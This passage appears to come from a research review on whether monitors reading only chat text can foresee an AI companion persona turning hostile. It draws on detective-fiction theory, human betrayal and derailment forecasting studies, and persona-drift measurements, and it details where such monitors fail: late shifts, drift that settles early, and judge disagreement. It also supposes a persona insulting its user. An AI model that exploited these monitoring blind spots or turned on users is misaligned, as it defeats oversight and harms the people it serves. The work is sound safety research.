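Their main example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926). Dr. Sheppard, the victim's physician, narrates the novel and assists the detective, Hercule Poirot. The main suspect is Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needed money and has disappeared. The murderer is Sheppard, who used a dictaphone recording to fake an alibi. All the clues are in his own narration, so the novel resembles a chat log more than most mysteries do, because much of a monitor's evidence about a persona is also the persona's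 own text.

In the model, a reader is a function that takes the first *i* paragraphs of a story and returns a probability for each suspect. The gullible reader takes the text at face value, believing Sheppard's alibi and suspecting Paton more when his secret marriage is revealed. The brilliant reader makes the best possible use of the clues in the story. This reader uses a moved chair to infer where the dictaphone was hidden, and treats Sheppard's assurance that he has left nothing out as an evasion, not a denial of guilt.

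The know-it-all reader also knows everything about how such stories are written, including the author's habits and how many pages remain, but still can't foresee what is left to chance. Charles Dickens died before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and several other writers supplied endings. This reader would know how likely each ending was, given the half that Dickens wrote, but not which one a particular writer would choose. The same limit applies to predicting what a chatbot will write, because its software draws each token at random.

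Wagner and colleagues score every reader against the know-it-all. If *p*\*(*y*) is the probability that the know-it-all gives to suspect *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the reader in question gives, the reader's penalty is

*H* = −Σ *p*\*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

with the sum running over all suspects. The penalty is large when a reader gives little probability to someone whom the know-it-all thinks guilty. With four suspects and no information yet, every reader starts at log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A reader whose penalty later rises above 2 bits is worse off than someone who knows nothing, because the story has actively misled them. Wagner and colleagues call this strong surprise and write the excess as δ.

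Two more quantities complete the model. Clue effectiveness, Δ_coh, is how far the brilliant reader's penalty has fallen since the start, and it measures how much the clues are worth. The intelligence gap, Δ_intel, is how much more the brilliant reader's penalty has fallen than that of the reader in question. The central theorem is

δ + Δ_coh ≤ Δ_intel.

The definitions average over all the stories a writer might produce, but a single invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that, shortly before the solution, the know-it-all reader is already certain that Sheppard is the murderer. The penalty then depends only on the probability each reader gives him.

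| Reader | Probability given to Sheppard | Penalty | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 1/4 | 2 bits | |
| Brilliant reader, before the solution | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit better |
| Gullible reader, before the solution | 1/16 | 4 bits | 2 bits worse |

The surprise is 2 bits, the clues are worth 1 bit, and the gap between the two readers is 3 bits. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that if the clues are worth anything, the story can't have misled a reader who interprets them as well as the brilliant reader does, because the gap for that reader is zero.

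Real readers nevertheless enjoy stories that seem both surprising and well prepared. Wagner and colleagues explain this by modeling the reader in two parts. One part reads forward without knowing the solution, and the other rereads the same paragraphs knowing it. The hindsight gap is how much more informative the clues become on the second reading. If a reader gave Sheppard a probability of 1/16 the first time and would give him 1/2 on looking back, the hindsight gap is 3 bits.

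A monitor always reads a conversation forward and doesn't get a second pass. The model implies that a warning may have been possible even if the people in the conversation were shocked, because a better reader might have foreseen the turn. It also implies that the feeling of having missed something obvious doesn't prove that a warning was possible, because that feeling comes from the second pass.

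When a story's solution has no connection to the earlier clues, critics call it a *deus ex machina*, and in the model not even the brilliant reader can predict it before the end. When the clues are informative, each one lowers the brilliant reader's penalty a little further, so the writer of a longer story has to either mislead the gullible reader more strongly or give less away. Similarly, a persona that gave small signs of turning adversarial in every message would become easier to catch as the chat went on, provided the monitor could recognize those signs.

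### Poirot, Holmes and the man with the twisted lip

To test the model on real stories, Wagner and colleagues used o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, as a gullible reader. They instructed it to treat the events as real, ignore the writer's interests and estimate the most likely truth, even if it was boring. It read ten Poirot stories by Christie and nine Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, each split into about 25 segments, and picked a suspect after each segment. The surprise score is the share of segments at which its pick was wrong. Twenty people read some of the same stories in the same way and chose from a list of four suspects.

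| Measure | Poirot | Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise: how often the gullible reader was wrong | 0.642 (10 stories) | 0.342 (9 stories) |
| Coherence: how often people were right | 0.661 (5 stories) | 0.751 (6 stories) |
| Fair play: people's accuracy minus the gullible reader's | 0.325 | 0.067 |

(The last row isn't exactly what the other two would give, presumably because people read only 11 of the 19 stories.)

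In the Holmes stories, people did well, but hardly any better than a reader who took everything at face value. In the Poirot stories, people were usually right even though a face-value reading was usually wrong. This is the most encouraging result for text-only monitoring in the literature on fiction, since it suggests that a suspicious reader can still work out the truth from a text written to mislead. However, the sample is small, and some of the readers, including o3-mini, may have come across the solutions before because the stories are old and often reprinted.

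The scores also overstate how well readers foresee the answer, because they include the segments in which the detective names the culprit, where everyone is right. More importantly, the readers knew that a whodunit always has a culprit, and a random guess among four names would be right a quarter of the time. A monitor has to decide whether a persona will turn adversarial at all, and in nearly every conversation it won't. A comparable experiment would mix a handful of murder mysteries into hundreds of novels in which nobody commits a crime, without telling the readers which were which. Readers would presumably be much less accurate, and would suspect many innocent characters.

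The gullible reader did better than people on one story, Conan Doyle's "The Man with the Twisted Lip." In the story, Neville St. Clair disappears, and the obvious suspect is a beggar named Hugh Boone. The experiment counted Boone as the correct answer. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people may have discounted him because they expected a twist. A monitor that assumed every friendly persona was hiding something could make a similar mistake.

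There may be a simpler reason, though. In the story, Boone is St. Clair in disguise. Both names were on the list of suspects, so a reader who saw through the disguise and chose St. Clair would have been marked wrong. Christie's "The Disappearance of Mr. Davenheim" has the same problem, because the list included both Davenheim and the petty thief he pretends to be. "The Man with the Twisted Lip" is therefore poor evidence that expecting a twist backfires, although the idea is plausible.

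### Machines that follow a planted clue

To track suspense in short stories, David Wilmot and Frank Keller used a language model in 2020 to estimate how uncertain a reader would be about what comes next, and treated a drop in that uncertainty as a signal. Wagner and colleagues object that uncertainty also falls when a story fools the reader. Suppose a reader of *Ackroyd* becomes 97% confident that Paton did it and gives each of the other three suspects 1%. The reader's uncertainty has dropped from 2 bits to about a quarter of a bit, but the reader is wrong. Measures of how much a belief changes have a related weakness, because they count a move away from the truth the same as a move toward it. Likewise, a monitor's high confidence about a persona's character would not by itself make the monitor more likely to be right.

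*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach that follows individual clues, dividing each into a foreshadow, a trigger and a payoff. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the foreshadow comes when one of Sir Henry's boots vanishes from his hotel. The trigger comes when the investigation uncovers the hound and its owner's need for something that carries a scent. The payoff is the explanation that the villain took the boot to train the hound to hunt Sir Henry.

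Yun and colleagues had language models search summaries of 148 books for foreshadowing and its payoff, and kept 629 such pairs. The typical distance between the two was 13 sentences, and the longest was 230. They then gave a model a description of the foreshadowing, showed it the summary one sentence at a time, and asked at each point whether the payoff had arrived. An answer within three sentences of the actual payoff counted as correct.

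GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was correct in 58% of cases. It announced the payoff too early 235 times and too late only 17 times. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, was too early in 601 of the 629 cases. The models tended to announce the payoff when a relevant character or keyword came up, before the event itself. Turning the trigger into an explicit condition that had to hold first raised GPT-4.1-mini's score to 70% and cut its early announcements to 166. Current models would probably do better still. Even with the clue identified and its eventual payoff given, most of the tested models' mistakes were early announcements.

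A live monitor would have neither advantage. It would have to pick out the important line from all the unimportant ones, and the collection doesn't help with that because Yun and colleagues kept a foreshadow only if it had a payoff and could be read as deliberate foreshadowing "only in hindsight". The collection therefore has no cases where a hotel simply lost a boot, so nobody can use it to calculate how much a missing boot should raise a reader's suspicion. The clues also differ in kind from those in a chat. Nearly half are physical objects, and only about a tenth are things that a character says, which make up almost all of a conversation with Gus.

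### Whether a model leaves clues before a turn that nobody planned

Christie knew that Sheppard was guilty when she wrote his first page. A model may write Gus's friendly replies with no ending planned, and it could have learned from novels to write twists without learning to prepare the reader for them.

Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*. They cut off 30 amateur mystery stories just before the solution. GPT-4o wrote two new endings for each story, one of them after seeing examples, and a small model called Phi-3-mini wrote another. Four students with experience in literary studies rated all four endings and chose the most surprising. The original human endings got 58 of the 120 votes, GPT-4o's two versions got 58 combined, and Phi-3-mini's got 4.

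GPT-4o's endings often added details and backstory that the earlier text didn't support. In one story, a British agent is following a Soviet spy who wears a red scarf. After hearing that she has been murdered, he sees a red scarf in a colleague's car. In the original ending, the colleague is a double agent who killed her for defecting, which explains the scarf. In GPT-4o's ending, she is alive, and she and the British agent have apparently known each other all along.

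Here a model produced a twist that the human author hadn't planned and the earlier pages didn't foreshadow. Those pages couldn't have foreshadowed every ending, since they led to four different ones. A reader who had worked out the human author's solution from the scarf would have been wrong about GPT-4o's. The experiment differs from a persona turning adversarial in the middle of a chat, because the model took over a text that somebody else had written and the prompt asked it for a surprising twist. A model that has written all of Gus's lines might continue them more consistently.

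Wagner and colleagues also had 14 model configurations write whole detective stories, paragraph by paragraph. The prompts named the culprit at every step and asked for scattered clues and an innocent character who looks guilty. Misleading the gullible reader wasn't difficult, and Gemini-2.5-pro reached a surprise score of 0.798, higher than Christie's average. Fair play was harder. In 6 of 10 stories by Llama-3.3-70B and 4 of 10 by GPT-4o, the know-it-all reader had no worthwhile advantage over the gullible one. The clues may have been useless in some of these stories, and in others so plain that the gullible reader could follow them too. Since models can fail to plant subtle clues even when explicitly told to, it would be rash to assume that they do so reliably when nobody has asked.

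Wagner and colleagues also gave Gemini-3-flash the unfinished stories to solve, sometimes together with earlier stories by the same model. It did well even without the earlier stories, and they concluded that knowing the setup was enough for nearly perfect performance. Every story has one culprit and one decoy, so a reader who knows this hardly needs the clues. A detector trained on conversations in which researchers scripted a persona's betrayal might likewise learn the script, and its score would then be poor evidence of how well it detects unscripted turns.

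Fiction also contains warning signs that mislead. In one of the stories that Bissell and colleagues used, a menacing crime writer lunges at an admirer with a knife and says it is for inspiration. The students preferred the ending in which the admirer turns out to be the killer. Mystery writers make innocent characters look sinister on purpose, so training data that includes their work contains many threatening remarks that are never acted on. It is unknown how their number compares with that of threatening remarks that are acted on.

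These experiments cover only turns that an author or a prompt called for. The method that Wagner and colleagues used to approximate the know-it-all reader could also be used to study spontaneous turns. They stopped a story at set points, had the generating model write between 5 and 20 continuations from each, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. A researcher could stop a companion chat after each of Gus's replies, generate continuations from there and count how many become hostile. If the proportion rises before the turn, the risk was building up in the text. Readers who saw only the conversation so far could then try to judge where the risk was high. This would take far more than 20 continuations from each point, because with a 1% risk of hostility, a batch of 20 would contain no hostile continuations about 82% of the time.

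### Why a clue can look obvious afterwards and still predict nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The literary scholar Vera Tobin has argued that it can make any solution to a mystery seem inevitable. Wagner and colleagues accept that this is a problem for their account, which assumes that the solution leads readers to a correct view of the clues. They use the term "faux fair play" for cases where a reader feels that the mystery was solvable even though the clues never supported the solution.

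Their survey data fit that worry. After each story, participants rated how fair, coherent and surprising it had been. Fairness ratings correlated at 0.65 with coherence ratings, but at only 0.25 with the measured fair-play score, which depends on how well participants had guessed. Participants' sense of having had a fair chance was thus tied much more closely to whether the story made sense at the end than to how well they had done along the way.

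Searching backwards also makes coincidences easy to find. Suppose Gus's eight friendly replies contain 40 harmless sentences, each with a 5% chance of sounding sinister to someone who knows about the ninth reply. The chance that at least one will sound sinister is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The reader will remember any sentence that fits and forget the others. The reader would also have picked out different sentences if the outcome had been different. If Gus had confessed his love in the ninth reply instead of insulting the user, "you're lucky to have me" would have looked like foreshadowing of that.

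Good writers make twists harder to foresee by choosing clues that explain the ending without giving it away. In Bissell and colleagues' ratings, each extra point for predictability, on a five-point scale, cut the odds that an ending would be voted most surprising by 39%. Each extra point for being explainable afterwards raised those odds by about a third. The twists that people remember and imitate are therefore likely to be ones whose clues gave ordinary readers little warning. People who base their intuitions about foreshadowing on famous novels will tend to overrate subtle hints, whereas the experiment with John's coffee suggests that readers act on blunt ones.

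The practical remedy is to collect readers' judgments before they know the outcome, as Wagner and colleagues did by having participants name a suspect after every paragraph. For chat logs, that would mean giving people conversations that stop at various points, most from chats that stayed friendly, and asking them to mark anything that worries them. If readers mark Gus's question about the evenings no more often in chats that later turned adversarial than in those that didn't, it was never a warning, even if it looks chilling next to his ninth reply.

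## Records of human conversations that end in betrayal or attack

Records of quarrels between Wikipedia editors and broken alliances in online games show who turned on whom, and when. The same archives also hold thousands of similar conversations in which nobody turned, which researchers can use for comparison. Human records therefore allow a fairer test of early warning than fiction, where an author decides where to put the clues. However, they only test predictions about people, who may show warning signs for reasons that don't apply to a language model.

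### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, who each command a European power just before the First World War. Each season, they exchange messages, mostly in private, and then submit moves that all take effect at once. The game has no dice, and a lone player often lacks the units for a successful attack, so success depends largely on persuading other players to support the attack with their own units. In one game, Germany proposed a joint campaign to Austria. Austria called it a perfect plan, promised to follow through, thanked Germany and then invaded German territory.

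Niculae and colleagues could identify friends and traitors without interpreting the messages, because support and invasion both appear in the players' orders. They started from 249 online games with 145,000 messages and looked for pairs of players who had supported each other over at least three seasons. They counted such a friendship as a betrayal if it ended with two or more hostile acts, and they counted the first player to attack as the betrayer. They matched these betrayals with lasting friendships partly by length, because about 35% of two-season friendships broke down, compared with 23% of those that had lasted ten seasons or more. The published collection contains 500 sequences of exchanges between allies, according to the project's web page, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!* (2015).

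The analysis covers only the period when the victim was still cooperating. The two players differed in tone and planning only in friendships that later ended in betrayal, and the differences changed as the betrayal approached.

| Feature of the messages | Over the whole friendship | Shortly before the betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Betrayer more positive than victim | Betrayer becomes more positive still |
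| Politeness | Betrayer slightly more polite | Betrayer becomes less polite, victim more polite |
| Words about future plans | Victim uses more | Victim's use increases |

Four or more seasons before the betrayal, the two players' messages showed no difference, possibly because the betrayer hadn't yet thought of it.

Of these results, the one for positive sentiment is the best supported. The web page also describes betrayers as much more polite, but chance alone would produce a politeness gap as large as the one measured over the whole friendship about 9% of the time. Niculae and colleagues tested more than a dozen features, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The late reversal in politeness, if real, shows how a monitor that averaged Gus's politeness over a whole conversation could miss a sudden change at the end.

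Together, the features predicted little. A classifier given a single season of messages distinguished doomed friendships from lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common answer. The best version used only the potential betrayer's messages. A second classifier, meant to distinguish the final stage of a doomed friendship from its earlier seasons, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every season.

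Niculae and colleagues point out that the players themselves performed at chance level, but this follows from how they chose the friendships to study. They included only those in which the victim kept cooperating, so every victim had failed to act on any suspicion. A player who suspected betrayal and attacked first would have counted as the betrayer. The study is therefore weak evidence that software can detect coming betrayal in these messages better than people can.

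### Arguments that end in a personal attack

On Wikipedia's talk pages, friendliness is a good sign. Zhang and colleagues found that conversations that stayed civil were more likely to open with thanks, a greeting or a hedge such as "it seems", while those that ended in a personal attack were more likely to open with a direct question or a sentence starting with "you". The pattern probably differs from Diplomacy because a traitor needs the victim's trust until the last moment, whereas an irritated editor has little to gain by hiding the irritation. A monitor wouldn't know in advance whether Gus resembled the traitor or the editor, so it couldn't tell whether extra warmth from him was worrying or reassuring.

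When the future attacker opened the conversation, the other editor's reply also contained more second-person pronouns than usual, perhaps because that editor was pushing back. When the other editor opened, the first comment looked much like the opening of a civil conversation, and clearer signs appeared once the future attacker joined in.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well a classifier and human volunteers could pick the conversation that would end in an attack from a matched pair, given only the first comment and its reply. The classifier, which used politeness and the purpose of each comment, chose correctly 61.6% of the time. On a sample of 100 pairs, the majority vote of three volunteers was right 72% of the time. On the 282 pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment, the classifier's accuracy was 67.4%, so it wasn't just detecting attacks already under way. However,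 choosing between two conversations is easier than judging one, because the reader knows that exactly one of them will go wrong.

Some attacks seem to come without warning. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Two of them read 198 threads that had turned toxic after a harmless opening post, and looked for a comment before the first toxic one where the discussion had started to go wrong. They found none in 34 threads (17%). In the 159 threads where they agreed there was one, the first such comment came a median of three comments before the first toxic one. The two readers knew how each thread ended, which makes signs easier to find, so the share of threads with no usable warning is probably higher than 17%.

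Many of the warning signs were fairly open. Of the warning comments already labeled for tone, 43% expressed bitter frustration and 23% impatience. Individual words were less helpful. Negations such as "not" appeared in 70% of warning comments, but also in 55% of ordinary ones.

Imran and colleagues also had language models summarize how each discussion was developing and estimate from the summary whether it would turn toxic. With the best settings, this method caught 86% of the toxic threads, and 95% of its alarms were correct. But the researchers had excluded the 34 threads that turned toxic suddenly, and if the method had missed all of those, it would have caught about 71%. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold after seeing the results. On an independent collection of GitHub threads, the best F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

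### Forecasting one comment at a time

A live monitor has to decide after every comment whether to raise an alarm. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced CRAFT, a program that does this for personal attacks. Earlier methods read only a fixed stretch of the conversation or required the time of the event to be known in advance. When CRAFT caught an attack, its first alarm came an average of three comments ahead on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. More than half of the Wikipedia warnings came at least three hours before the attack, but that is because editors reply slowly. A chatbot replies in seconds, so the number of messages is more relevant for Gus.

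CRAFT also made some use of the order of comments, which can affect their meaning. When the researchers shuffled the comments before an alarm in Wikipedia conversations, the alarm disappeared in about a fifth of cases.

Tran and colleagues compared CRAFT with 12 other models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for being rude or hostile. The researchers paired each of these with a civil conversation of similar length under the same original post. They trained the models on some of the pairs and tested them on others, always hiding the final comment.

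| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean horizon (comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (2019) | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

Gemma2 9B, a Google model, was the most accurate of the 13 models, but it still raised false alarms in about a third of the civil conversations. All 13 are small by current standards, and newer models may do better.

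Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on following the conversation. When Tran and colleagues showed Gemma2 only the latest comment each time, its accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, to 68.7%. This suggests it mainly recognizes comments that are already tense. Training favors this, because the models learn only from the moment just before the final comment. In the Reddit data, unlike the Wikipedia data, nobody had checked that the earlier comments were civil, so some alarms may be responses to earlier rudeness.

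Hostility is much harder to foresee than to recognize. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, trained a small model called BART on the Wikipedia conversations. It was right 95.5% of the time when the text included the attack, but 65.4% when the text stopped just before it. With only the first two comments, accuracy fell to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

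The same study shows how much accuracy depends on which harmless conversations are used for comparison. BART predicted attacks with 84% accuracy on another Reddit collection, where the harmless conversations were ones in which a reply had persuaded the original poster. Telling a successful persuasion from a fight is presumably easier than telling an argument that stays civil from one that doesn't.

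### When a forecast should change its mind

The usual scoring treats an alarm as final, even if the forecaster later lowers its estimate because the argument has cooled. Tran and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called forecast recovery. A recovery happens when a forecaster raises an alarm but no longer expects an attack after the last comment it sees. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if an attack follows. The score is

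Recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / all conversations.

Gemma2 made correct recoveries in 8.4% of conversations and incorrect ones in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8 percentage points. Without the earlier comments, its score was −4.7. The small change in accuracy therefore greatly understates how much these comments helped it judge whether tension had passed. Mistral 7B was almost as accurate as Gemma2 and had a higher recovery score, +2.9. CRAFT had the highest score, +4.9, but it also had far more false alarms to withdraw.

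The score equals the accuracy of the forecaster's final estimate minus its ordinary accuracy. Gemma2's accuracy would therefore have been 72.8% if only its final estimate had counted. A live monitor can't use that advantage, because nobody can know in advance which comment will be the last before an attack.

### How people hold back

In 2026, Kim and colleagues measured how well people do at the same comment-by-comment task. Nine student volunteers read Reddit conversations as a game. After each comment, they could either reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would end in an attack. Each volunteer played two main rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack, and learned after each conversation whether the guess had been right. The game used 84 different conversations.

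In the second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same sample. The trade-off was that they missed more attacks and gave later warnings. They caught 55.6% of the attacks, and their overall accuracy was 70%, about the same as the model's. Their false alarm rate had been 24.4% in the first round, but the drop was only from 11 false alarms to 7 out of 45, so it may be luck. The gap between the volunteers and the model is less likely to be due to chance.

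Kim and colleagues used the model's estimated probability of an attack as a measure of tension. On average, the volunteers raised the alarm when this estimate was 0.61, while the model did so at 0.72, so the volunteers weren't simply waiting for stronger evidence. But they seemed to time their alarms better. The estimate fell after the next comment in 61% of the cases where the model had raised an alarm, and in only 24% of the cases where a volunteer had.

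Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back from raising an alarm when they expect calm to return. This is plausible, but part of the difference would appear even if they didn't. The model raises an alarm when its estimate of the risk is unusually high, and a noisy estimate tends to fall after a peak. People's alarms don't depend on that estimate, so the estimate is less likely to fall after them. A more direct test would be to ask the volunteers at each tense moment what they expected the next comment to be like.

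The method that Kim and colleagues built from this idea gives the forecaster a way to check before it raises an alarm:

1. Gemma2 estimates the probability of an attack after each comment. If the estimate stays below the threshold, nothing happens.
2. If it passes the threshold, a second model, trained on conversations from the same forum, writes ten possible next comments.
3. Gemma2 estimates the probability again after each of the ten.
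4. If at least eight of the new estimates are below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

In one conversation about Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships, a user asked whether another wanted to stop people from calling the actor creepy. Gemma2 would have raised an alarm, but the system waited because nine of its ten simulated replies were calm. The real reply lowered the estimated risk of an attack, and the question turned out to be a sincere request for clarification. In another conversation, the system waited for the same reason and the next comment was less tense, but the argument became heated again and ended in an attack. The system couldn't predict this because it simulated only the next comment.

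The table compares this selective waiting with simpler alternatives on the full set of test conversations.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Mean horizon (comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| Waiting when simulated replies are calm | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Waiting at random, about as often | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% | 3.8 |
| Higher threshold, chosen using the test data | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% | 3.7 |

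The method prevents 76 false alarms per 1,000 civil conversations but misses 77 more attacks per 1,000 conversations that end in one. That can be worthwhile where attacks are rare, but most of the change just replaces one kind of error with the other. Raising the threshold alone would achieve the same false positive rate and catch 1.6 percentage points fewer attacks, so the simulations improve detection by roughly that much.

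On Wikipedia, the method lowered the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and a well-chosen threshold did better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the data were selected. The Wikipedia conversations contain no rude comments before the final one, so participants had few tense moments to recover from.

The real replies also suggest how conversations recover. People more often discussed the meaning of a word or softened a claim with "I would argue" after the system waited, and more often used phrases such as "people like you" or "you sound like" after it raised the alarm. A monitor could look for the same contrast in both the user's and the persona's messages.

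### From people to chatbots

The Diplomacy cues are the hardest to apply to language models, because they may depend on the writer planning a betrayal. Niculae and colleagues suggest that betrayers write so positively to compensate for what they are about to do. Betrayers also benefit from the victim's trust and could lose the game without it. A model writing Gus's friendly replies may not be planning an attack and may have nothing to gain from being trusted. It could still imitate the pattern if it had learned it from deceptive people's writing, but we can't tell from records of human players whether it does.

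Forum quarrels require less from the model. Pre-training data includes many arguments in which both sides become steadily more irritable. If a chat starts to resemble the first half of such an argument, a hostile reply becomes a more natural continuation, even if the model has no feelings. Some of the warning signs would then be in the user's messages, just as some of the cues on Wikipedia came from editors who never attacked anyone. But post-training discourages the open irritation that readers noticed on GitHub, so a persona might turn hostile without first showing irritation.

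The accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the test conversations were selected so that half went wrong. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil noted in 2019 that a rare event requires a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks. Gemma2 would raise false alarms in about a third of harmless chats, and even the volunteers would do so in nearly one in six.

Simulating the rest of a conversation may work better for chatbots than for people. On Reddit, a model has to guess what a stranger will write. The company behind a companion app could use the same model and system prompt to generate its persona's next reply ten times before the user sees any of them, though it would still have to guess the user's later messages. To detect jailbreaks, researchers have also tried simulating later turns of a conversation.

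The risk of waiting for one more message also differs. On a forum, waiting too long usually results in an insult that a moderator can remove. If Gus has begun to sound short-tempered, a monitor might reasonably wait to see whether he calms down. But if the user is in crisis or has asked how to make a poison, the next reply could do serious harm, and even a small chance of that might justify an alarm.

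## Measuring persona drift from the model's text alone

A persona can change without showing the irritation that serves as a warning sign in forum users. To detect subtler changes, researchers count features of a model's wording, ask it test questions partway through a conversation, or have a second model grade the transcript. Nearly all of this work measures whether a model loses its tone or forgets its instructions, rather than whether it becomes hostile. These measures can still provide early warning, but only if they change before the unwanted behavior starts.

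### Questions in the middle of a coding session

In ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues asked 25 questions unrelated to the task in copies of a long coding session, then discarded the copies. This let them test the model at many points without affecting the rest of the session. The questions covered the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and attitude to coding.

Any long text might change a model's answers, whatever it is about, so they also asked each question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers without knowing which text had come before. It gave 0 for a firm personal claim with no hedging and 3 for the usual assistant tone. The drift gap is

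gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session,

so a positive gap means that the session made the model sound less like the default Assistant.

In the main comparison, 23 models answered five questions about coding at up to 12 points in a session of 9,643 messages. The gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, and was +1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which was tested at only one. It was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. The table shows a selection.

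| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | +0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The last column shows little change for Opus 4.1, but its score had little room to fall because the model already sounded less like an assistant after filler than Haiku 4.5 did after the real session. A monitor that measures only change would miss a persona that was unusual from the start.

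The session also came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so models from other companies were continuing replies that a Claude model had written. Some of their drift may come from imitating Claude's tone.

Across six of the models that drifted, questions about the relationship, such as "Are we friends?", produced an average gap of 0.63, compared with 0.09 for questions about identity. The company behind a companion app could use the same method to ask Gus, in a copy that is then discarded, what he thinks of the user, but a monitor with only the transcript couldn't. It is also unknown whether the answers would become negative before a hostile reply, because the coding sessions weren't chosen for having hostile replies.

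### Which features of the wording changed

Ding and colleagues also counted six features of the answers:

- hedging phrases, such as "as an AI" or "I don't have"
- phrases of opinion or preference, such as "I love" or "my favorite"
- whether the answer names a favorite from a fixed list, such as Python or Beethoven, without hedging
- em dashes
- paragraph breaks
- length

They then looked for the weighted combination of these features along which 600 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied most. At the drifted end of this scale, answers were longer and had more paragraph breaks and phrases of preference. Paragraph breaks had the largest weight. The judge's low scores clustered at the same end, which is some evidence that the shift isn't just a quirk of the judge. Some of this agreement is expected, though, because three of the six features count hedges and firm preferences, which the judge's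 scale also measures.

These word lists fit only one kind of persona. Gus, a retired gardener, would be counted as drifted as early as his first message, because he often says "I love" and "I think". A monitor for Gus would need a baseline of his normal wording and how much it varies between harmless conversations.

That variation is a problem even for a well-described persona. *Back in Style* (2026) tested whether simulated personas used features such as hedging as often as their instructions specified. The match was weaker in single conversations than in averages across all of a persona's conversations, because single conversations are noisier. A live monitor has only one conversation to measure. The instructions barely changed politeness, since helpful models are already polite.

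Some statistics also change in any long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that when two models talked to each other, their vocabulary narrowed, they reused more of their own or each other's wording, and they moved steadily away from the original topic. A monitor that treated these trends as warnings would probably raise false alarms in many long, friendly chats.

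### Drift that appears early and stays level

Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 messages to see when drift begins. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message. Haiku 4.5 went from 0.24 at message 1 to 0.64 at message 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from almost no gap at message 5 to 0.68 by message 25. Opus 4.1 never showed a clear gap. After the early rise, the gaps in the other three models fluctuated. The measurements did not establish a sustained climb, which a monitor could have followed toward a danger point.

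A larger test used 57 sessions from 29 people, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering the questions. The average gap was 0.165 and slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Shuffling a session's text, or replacing it with an unrelated real session, changed the result by less than 0.02. The model's tone therefore seems to depend more on the kind of text in its context than on a gradual change in its relationship with the user.

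A score that settles by message 25 and looks much the same thousands of messages later can't show when a session is about to go wrong. It might still identify riskier sessions, but only if sessions with larger gaps went wrong more often, which the study doesn't measure.

The measured gap also depends on the judge. Over the 57 sessions, the average gap was +0.17 with the Claude judge, −0.12 with a GPT judge, and +0.04 by consensus of five judges. Judges' results can differ in direction when the shift is this small, but they are more consistent for large shifts. Two judges that graded the same 250 answers from Haiku 4.5 found gaps of 0.90 and 0.82. Newer models also vary widely. In tests on ten sessions in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model, and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

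A text measure can also disagree with one based on activations. Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions by the judge's scores, with an average gap of 0.47. Lu and colleagues found that the same model's activations generally stayed stable in coding conversations, though these were much shorter.

ContextEcho connects drift to one unwanted behavior, ignoring a request for brevity. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single line of code with no explanation late in the main session, Sonnet 4.6's answers were almost 14 times as long as after filler. Requests for a one-word answer or an exact piece of data showed no such effect. The researchers measured tone and length in the same snapshots, so the results don't show which changed first. They advise against using the scores to call one model safer than another.

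### Comparing messages with example sentences

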